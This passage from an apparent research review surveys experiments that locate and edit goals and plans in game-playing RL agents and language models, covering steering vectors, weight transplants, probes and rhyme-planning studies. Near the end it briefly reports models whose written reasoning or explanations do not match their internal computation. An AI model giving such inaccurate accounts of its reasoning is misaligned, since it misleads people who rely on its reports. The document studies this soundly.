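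If that's right, the corner is harder to edit than the cheese because there is no stored location to change. Adding Turner's vector can strengthen the corner's pull, but subtracting it doesn't weaken that pull. Altering channel 121 does weaken it somewhat, but the mouse still missed the cheese in 48% of the test mazes. The same late layer contains several other channels that push the mouse in particular directions.

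## Attempts to find or change the goals of other game-playing agents

The mouse looked for only one kind of object, so it's hard to tell whether an edit changed its goal or its record of where the cheese is. An agent that pursues several kinds of object allows a better test, because researchers can try to switch it from one kind to another.

### Keys in a fixed order

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town extended the maze work to several targets. Its agent plays Heist, a game from the same collection as the mouse's maze. In the hardest levels, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. The network has five convolutional layers instead of the mouse's 15, and plays almost perfectly.

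The researchers studied how the agent chooses between targets and found that it mostly follows a habit. Even when they removed every lock, so that it could walk straight to the gem, it took the blue key first about 93% of the time.

Because the maze network had cheese channels, the researchers tested whether the agent had separate channels for each target. They recorded the agent's walk through a T-shaped maze and made four versions of it, each with a different object at the end of one arm. The same channels were active in all four, but at different strengths. The channels' average activations rose and fell together along the walk, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers tested. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because many networks would produce similar averages for four pictures that differ only in one small object. But sparse autoencoders, which re-express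 a layer's activations as a larger set of features, didn't find separate features for each object either.

To test whether the strength of shared channels encodes the target, the researchers changed that strength by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. They ran the test in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm. When they added 4.8 in the fourth layer, the agent took the green key 94% of the time, and when they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key 52% of the time. It could still navigate. Steering vectors like those used on the mouse were far less effective.

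The gem was harder to select. The best result was 50%, from editing the first layer, compared with 3% from editing the fourth. The researchers also couldn't predict which number would select which object, so they had to find useful values by trial and error.

### A goal signal or a progress signal?

They attribute the effect to what they call spatial gating. Some channels have strongly negative values in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and these values rise towards zero as it collects the objects. In one level, a channel's average went from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive number therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. Spatial gating doesn't explain why subtracting a number sends the agent to the red key.

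On this account, the edit changes the network's record of its progress, so the agent skips to a later step of the same routine it learned in training. The write-up also doesn't mention swapping the keys between arms in this test. If the green key was always in the same arm, the edit may have made the agent favour a direction as much as a key.

In a second experiment, the researchers set activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time, although it could still walk anywhere. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions whichever object they contained, so this edit controls where the agent goes, not what kind of object it seeks. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. Zero is also within the channels' normal range, whereas most successful edits to single channels needed values more extreme than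 99.9% of those in ordinary play.

The researchers conclude that a network with several targets can reuse one set of channels for all of them, so results from agents with one goal may not apply to agents with several. They tested one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in its training.

### Probes that did no better than the input

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for goals inside an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for many achievements, which require it to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. Many achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author chose the game because an agent that could apply one planning ability to many subgoals should do well in it. The agent is a transformer with about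 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps, and it receives recent observations as well as the current one.

The author trained linear probes to predict four things from the agent's activations: the next achievement, the next type of item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. For example, if the agent has wood and is standing beside a crafting table, its next action is easy to guess from the observation alone. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

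The author takes this to mean that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals in its activations. The matching accuracies don't establish that, because an agent could compute a goal from its observation, store it and use it, and a probe on the observation would still be just as accurate. In Sokoban, the two kinds of probe gave very different results because working out a route takes many steps. Separating the probes' results in Craftax would require situations where two agents, or one agent at two times, see the same things but then act differently.

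The failed steering is better evidence, but the researchers may have added the wrong vectors. A probe that predicts "will gather wood next" may rely mostly on whether trees are nearby. In that case, adding its vector would change the network's representation of nearby trees without giving the agent the goal of gathering wood.

### Why steering can fail at a fork

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show a similar failure in a very simple case. They trained a small network to walk from a start square to a goal by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer one. They tested three existing methods that build their edit by comparing activations from walks along the upper route with those from the lower one. None of the three changed the agent's choice of route much.

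| Method | Takes upper route when steered up | Takes lower route when steered down |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Difference of averages (CAA) | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 86% | 92% |

This network has no memory, so its activations at the fork are the same whichever way the agent is about to go, and subtracting the activations for one choice from those for the other gives zero. The walks differ only after the fork, and a vector built from those later differences describes where the agent has ended up.

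Policy gradient steering uses the network's own sensitivity to its activations instead. For walks sampled from the unedited network, the vector is the average of

(*G* − *b*) · ∇ₕ ln *π*(*a* | *o*),

where *G* is the reward that followed action *a*, *b* is a typical reward, and *π*(*a* | *o*) is the probability of that action given the observation *o*. The last part is the direction in which to change the activations *h* to make the action more probable. If upward walks earn more than usual and downward ones less, the average points towards activations that favour going up. One demonstration of each route was enough to build a vector that worked about equally well.

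The edit gives the agent a preference that it didn't acquire in training, and requires storing only 32 numbers, compared with 484 for fine-tuning. Both routes end at the same goal, so the edit changes the plan but not the outcome. As with other steering vectors, success doesn't show that the network had stored a preference, because the method finds whatever change makes the desired actions more likely.

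Poupart and colleagues built separate vectors for three tactics (forks, pins and skewers) in Maia, a chess network that imitates human players. They built each vector from 40 puzzles by rewarding the network for playing the solution. On new puzzles of the same type, a vector multiplied the probability of the right move by about 1.5, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. The vectors evidently help with each other's puzzles, so the fork vector probably encourages tactical moves in general more than forks in particular.

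### Transplanting an objective

The Craftax study had more success with the weights. The author made copies of the trained agent and trained each for another 50 million steps, a twentieth of the original training, with a reward for only one thing. There were 12 such rewards:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
- placing stone on water or on lava

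Next, the author ranked the weights by how much retraining had changed them and copied only the most changed ones into the original agent, leaving its other weights as they were. Depending on the objective, copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained one, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

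Several checks suggest that these weights are related to the objectives. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a lot, as we would expect for two tasks that both require exploring and fighting. When the author retrained for the same reward five times with different random environments, many of the same weights appeared in all five sets. Five random selections of 25,000 weights from 5 million would almost never have even one in common. When the author transplanted the sets for two objectives at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

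The study doesn't compare these transplants with equally large transplants of other changed weights, so we can't tell how much the ranking matters. The retraining also penalized the absolute size of every change, which favours a few large changes over many small ones. The small number of weights is therefore partly a result of this penalty.

### A located target or a record of retraining?

The transplanted weights may be like a short software update, which can make a program do something quite different even if the program never had a setting for its purpose. They capture the difference between two agents compactly, but the original agent may not have stored its goal in the weights they replaced.

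If the transplanted weights were where the agent represents its goal, it should be possible to write a new goal there without training for it first. The transplant can't do this, because each objective needs its own retrained agent to supply the weights. The same weights should also work for different goals, as the input to Wentworth's search would. The author instead found sets of weights tied to particular objectives, and doubts that the method could point the agent at an arbitrary one.

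The author thinks the weights might evaluate how attractive actions are for each goal, but that they more likely strengthen reflexes the agent already had. After the agent is retrained to gather coal, for instance, the sight of coal may simply trigger mining more strongly. Reflexes could also explain how it makes a torch, which takes several steps, because the original agent had already earned rewards for such steps and could do them in order by responding to what it saw and carried.

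Success on the new reward also doesn't show that an agent has lost its old goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to seek one object each. The other 96 learned to seek one object and were then retrained on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. The researchers then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes that never appeared in training.

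The choices were fairly consistent. In the model that Brown and Young used, each object has a score, and the log odds that an agent prefers A to B are A's score minus B's, so an agent has a 73% chance of preferring A if A's score is 1 point higher. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often.

After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second object didn't have. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained to seek red crosses and then red rings would tend to value rings less than if the first object hadn't been red. Retraining these agents added to their old preferences instead of replacing them, even though it could change any number of weights.

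A Craftax agent with the weights for hunting cows might similarly go back to what it did before when there are no cows around. Its new goal is also uncertain. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that a mouse that goes for cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The edited agent might be after cows, food or any animal that doesn't fight back, and its score for killing cows would be the same in each case. Choices between pairs, like those in Brown and Young's mazes, could help distinguish these possible goals.

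### Agents that receive their goal as input

Some agents are given their goal, so researchers don't have to find it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that learns a list of numbers for each place and for the goal, and is drawn to places whose numbers resemble the goal's. When the researchers gave a patch in one room the same numbers as the goal, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it went on to reach the real goal. The edit changed which places resembled the goal, not the goal itself, much as an edit to the cheese channels makes an empty square look like cheese.

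Even when the goal input is known, the goal can be hard to edit deeper inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the language model GPT-OSS-20B moves through a grid towards a goal square. The researchers moved either the agent or the goal so that a different move became correct, then patched activations from one version into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while patching all the layers always did. Patching every layer is close to replacing the input, so its success doesn't show where the goal is represented. Single-layer patches may have failed because later layers can get the position from another source, as the Sokoban network does when its encoder supplies the board again at every tick.

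### Aims the agent never trained for

The experiments differ in what the researchers changed and in how new the resulting aim was.

| Experiment | What changed | Resulting behaviour | Was the aim new to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist, adding a number | All activations in a layer | Takes a different object first | No, each object was a target in training |
| Heist, zeroing regions | Activations for chosen places | Avoids those places | No, it still collects familiar objects |
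| Craftax, probe vectors | Activations | No change of goal | None resulted |
| Craftax, transplant | 0.01% to 1% of the weights | Pursues one task | Mostly not, ten of the 12 tasks already earned rewards |
| Two routes | Activations, using 32 numbers | Prefers one route | The preference was new, the routes and goal were not |
| Goal-conditioned agent | Representation of a patch | Detours into the patch | No, it seeks what resembles its goal |

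The two Craftax tasks that had earned no rewards of their own were placing stone on water and on lava, which the agent still did to get around. The weights transplanted for them also came from an agent trained on exactly those tasks.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* proposes a harder test. Its author trained a small network to pick up keys in a four-by-four grid, alternating between phases that mainly rewarded purple keys and phases that mainly rewarded blue ones, starting with purple. Early in training, the network needed longer than one phase to learn either task. Later it adapted to each change within a phase, and typically ended with an average reward between 0.9 and 0.95, out of a maximum of about 1. This happened with all ten random starting points, though some networks had temporary lapses.

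The author infers that the two versions share most of their skills and may keep the goal in a separate part of the network. The network's inputs don't indicate which colour is currently rewarded, so the difference must be in the weights. But small changes throughout the network during retraining could also allow quick switching. Researchers could check by moving the supposed goal part from a blue-key version into a purple-key version, much like the Craftax transplant.

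A harder test is to edit the weights so that the network collects yellow keys, which it has seen but never received the main reward for collecting. This would require working out how the network would encode "yellow" as a goal from how it encodes blue and purple, without training a yellow-key agent to copy from. The author planned to try this but hadn't yet made any edits.

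## Plans and goals inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. Most of its training consists of predicting how human texts continue. When people use such a model as an agent, they usually write its goal into the prompt. Researchers can ask whether the model represents words or moves it hasn't produced yet, and whether it represents the outcome it is working towards in a form that someone could change. The evidence on planned words is much better than the evidence on outcomes.

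### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line is about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

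To check, the researchers trained a replacement made of 30 million features for part of the model. Few of these features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognizable idea. They traced which features activated which others, then tested the result by changing the same features in Claude itself.

The model represented candidate rhymes at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". A transformer can use what it computed at earlier tokens whenever it writes a new one, so a word represented at the line break stays available until the line ends.

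The stored word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are usually active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different middle that led to "habit". The stored word is a plan representation, like the routes stored by the Sokoban agents.

The researchers also inserted a word by taking a feature for "green" from another poem and activating it on the line break. After a first line about grey clouds and rain, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to the inserted word. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word ("green" or "rabbit") in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the edit had no effect at any other token.

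Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model used to study it may have missed the relevant features. They also estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they mostly present the successes. Having two candidate words active at once goes beyond looking ahead along a single continuation, but the experiments don't show how the model compares the candidates, so they don't demonstrate search.

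### Planning forwards and backwards

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, but other researchers have looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a word as planned only if the model's representation of it causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (backward planning). A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin early, but it would write "is" anyway, so this wouldn't count as backward planning.

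The simplest test in the paper uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen-3 models, the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In this model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed, including the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

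The researchers use a second task to address the possible objection that "an accountant" is effectively a single long word and so involves no planning. The model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1", and few people would call "is 1 dog left" a single word. Smaller models could often work out the number but still wrote "are".

Both tasks require the model to look only a word or two ahead. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones rarely used it to shape the line far in advance.

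### Steering a rhyme in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report planning much more widely. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and used a steering vector instead of a trained replacement model. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the model's activations at the end of 85 lines of each kind and took

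*v* = 1.5 · (*m*₂ − *m*₁),

where *m*₁ is the average for lines ending like "sick" and *m*₂ the average for lines ending like "pain". They added *v* at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line as usual.

In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. The exceptions were the untuned versions of two small models that also rhymed worst without steering. In one example, the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "light". Steering therefore changed more than the last word.

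To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", it might supply "trick", even though the prompt no longer contains the rhyming word "brick". All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When lines had been steered toward a new rhyme, the models supplied that rhyme at similar rates, so the subject of the first line probably doesn't explain the result.

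They ran a similar test with questions. In all 23 models, steering at the question mark from an answer like "eye" towards one like "heart" made "an" rarer and "a" more common before the noun appeared. The small Qwen models that always chose "a" were tested with a different measure, so the results may not conflict. This test counts even a modest shift in how often a model writes "an", while the Qwen test required the right article to be the model's first choice.

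In one model, Gemma2 9B, the researchers found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the words being written. In the couplet about a brick house, they compared the scores of the words "sun" (from the steered ending "sun and rain") and "every" (from "every trick"). Without steering, "every" led by 2.6, or odds of about 13 to 1. With steering, "sun" led by 5.48, a shift of 8.08. Copying only the two heads' steered activity into the unsteered model gave "sun" a lead of 4.61, a shift of 7.21, or 89% of the full effect. In three other couplets, the share ranged from 59% to 93%. The heads attend to the first line throughout the second line but affect the choice of word only at certain points, usually near the end.

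Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a "universal mechanism" that is present in models from 1 billion parameters up. Their results support this if planning means that an expected rhyme or answer influences some of the words before it. The results don't show that a small model chooses its ending before it starts the line, as Claude seems to have done with "rabbit".

### The rhyme word and the line break

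Whether an edit is good evidence of planning depends largely on where it works. Any system that rhymes has to keep a record of the word it is rhyming with. Changing that record is much like changing the first line, and would alter the rhyme even if the model didn't use the record until it had to produce the rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence of a separate plan, because the line break has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the rhyme word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

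Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this difference in 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, their probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the words just after it. In ordinary prose, similar probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies, so the models don't represent every later word this way.

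They then patched activations from a line ending in "fear" into a run on the same line with "fright" as its last word. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with "fear" when they patched all layers at one token.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
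| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information it had stored at the line break. Patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme in the early layers, while patching the line break changed it from about layer 30 onwards. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. In the other models, the probes detected a rhyme at the line break, but it had almost no influence on the text.

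The experiment used only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples for each, and measured the final rhyme but not the words leading up to it. Still, the differences in the table are far too large to be sampling error. Nobody knows why this one model differs. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model is more than twice as large.

### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, a longer task than planning a rhyme for one line. The model has to reach a goal square on a grid. The prompt contains the whole grid as text and explains that "A" is the agent, "G" the goal and "#" a wall. The model reasons in writing, then gives one move.

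Judged against an optimal policy computed with A*, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% were on 15 by 15 grids. Walls had a larger effect than grid size, lowering the figure from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit like the mouse's preference for the top right corner.

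However, the model tended to move toward keys. In one set of grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves brought it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

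Probes were trained to find out what the model represents by classifying each square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. A two-layer probe was right about 70% of the time, while a linear probe was right only 39% of the time. The decoded map marks several squares around the true goal as the goal, but the most probable square is on average less than two steps from the right one. The map shows walls much less reliably.

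The researchers also checked whether the model's wrong moves would be right on the map that a probe decoded from it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that some failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of purpose. Overall, though, the model's moves fit the real grid better, with about 87% optimal there and 82.5% optimal on the decoded map. The decoded map is therefore at best a rough copy of whatever the model uses.

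Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before the written reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. It predicted longer stretches better before the reasoning, when it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because a path often continues in the same direction for several squares. The model seems to represent a rough route before it reasons, and mainly the next step by the time it answers. The accuracy of the decoded map also falls, from 75% to 60%.

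### Words, traits and outcomes

The patching experiment was the study's only causal test of the goal's location. The model's move changed when the researchers patched all layers together, but not when they patched any of the three single layers they tried. Patching never changed the move in 144 control runs where it should have stayed the same, so the method itself wasn't disrupting the model. The researchers did not use their probes to write a new goal into the decoded map. The linear probe's poor results suggest that this would be difficult, because the map doesn't seem to be stored in a form that a steering vector could easily change.

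Even a successful edit of this kind would only have changed a location, as in the mouse's maze. The model would still have been trying to reach the square marked "G". Distinguishing between a word, a trait and an outcome helps in judging what an edit to a language model achieves.

Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest train ticket. Editing a planned word might make its next sentence end in "green". Editing a trait might make it polite or cautious in everything it writes. Editing the outcome it seeks would make it look for the fastest train instead, on any website. It would try another route if that train was full and stop once it had the ticket. In a single test, an edit to a trait can look like an edit to the outcome. A very cautious agent might reject a cheap ticket because of a risky connection and happen to choose the fastest train. Researchers could tell the difference by adding a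 faster train with a risky connection and checking whether the agent chooses it.

The rhyme edits changed both the planned word and the words leading up to it. Within one line, the planned word resembles a goal even by the strict standard of Sen Sharma and colleagues, because it exists before the action, can be reached through different wordings and remains available until the line ends. But the editor has to supply the word each time, just as someone editing the mouse's cheese channel has to pick a square. An edit to the kind of outcome might instead make the model always end the second line with the opposite of the first line's last word.

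Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a task with a one-word answer, asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced its features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, it gave a synonym in all three languages. They could also replace the features for "small" with features for "hot" and leave the request for an opposite intact. The model therefore represents the kind of answer to give separately from the word it applies to. However, the synonym features had to be set to about six times their activation in the synonym prompt. The task also ends after one word, so the result doesn't show that an agent keeps a separate, editable representation of its goal while it takes dozens of steps and deals with obstacles.

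### Older models and harder tasks

These experiments used models much weaker than the strongest ones of October 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024 as Anthropic's lightweight model, and none of the open models has more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, because at higher settings it failed to finish reasoning about large, crowded grids within 10,000 tokens.

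The grid study left out grids where fog hides unexplored squares, after GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends in them. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made the same mistakes. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from its current square and hardly mentioned earlier moves. Newer models may well do better, so this is weak evidence about what current agents can plan.

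The effect of size is also hard to extrapolate. Planning for articles improved steadily with size in the Qwen models, whereas use of the line break appeared suddenly in one Gemma model but not in a larger Llama model. A current model might plan further ahead than any of these, or store its plans somewhere else.

### Plans in written reasoning

Maar and colleagues call a plan implicit if it is in the activations and explicit if the model writes it out. Models that reason before they answer can have both kinds. The written plan is in some ways more durable, because a sentence such as "go right twice, then up" stays in the input and the model can reread it at every step, while activations at one token can pass information on only through later computation.

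This may explain why the probe in the grid experiment could identify GPT-OSS-20B's chosen move only two thirds of the time, even though the model gives that move a probability close to 100% after its reasoning. The model may be reading its choice from the text when it writes the answer, without first storing it where the researchers placed their probe.

Written plans are easy to read and rewrite, but they don't always match what happens inside the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one set of features estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In those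 cases, the answer must have influenced the model before it wrote the reasoning. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the Claude research, compared this to rhyming, since in both cases the ending comes first and the model writes towards it.

Retargeting such an agent therefore means dealing with several copies of its goal. Editing the activations leaves the original instruction and any plan the model has already written in the context, so the model can pick up the old goal again at the next token. Rewriting the text avoids that problem and needs no interpretability tools, but it doesn't remove tendencies that came from training, which may include GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to keys.
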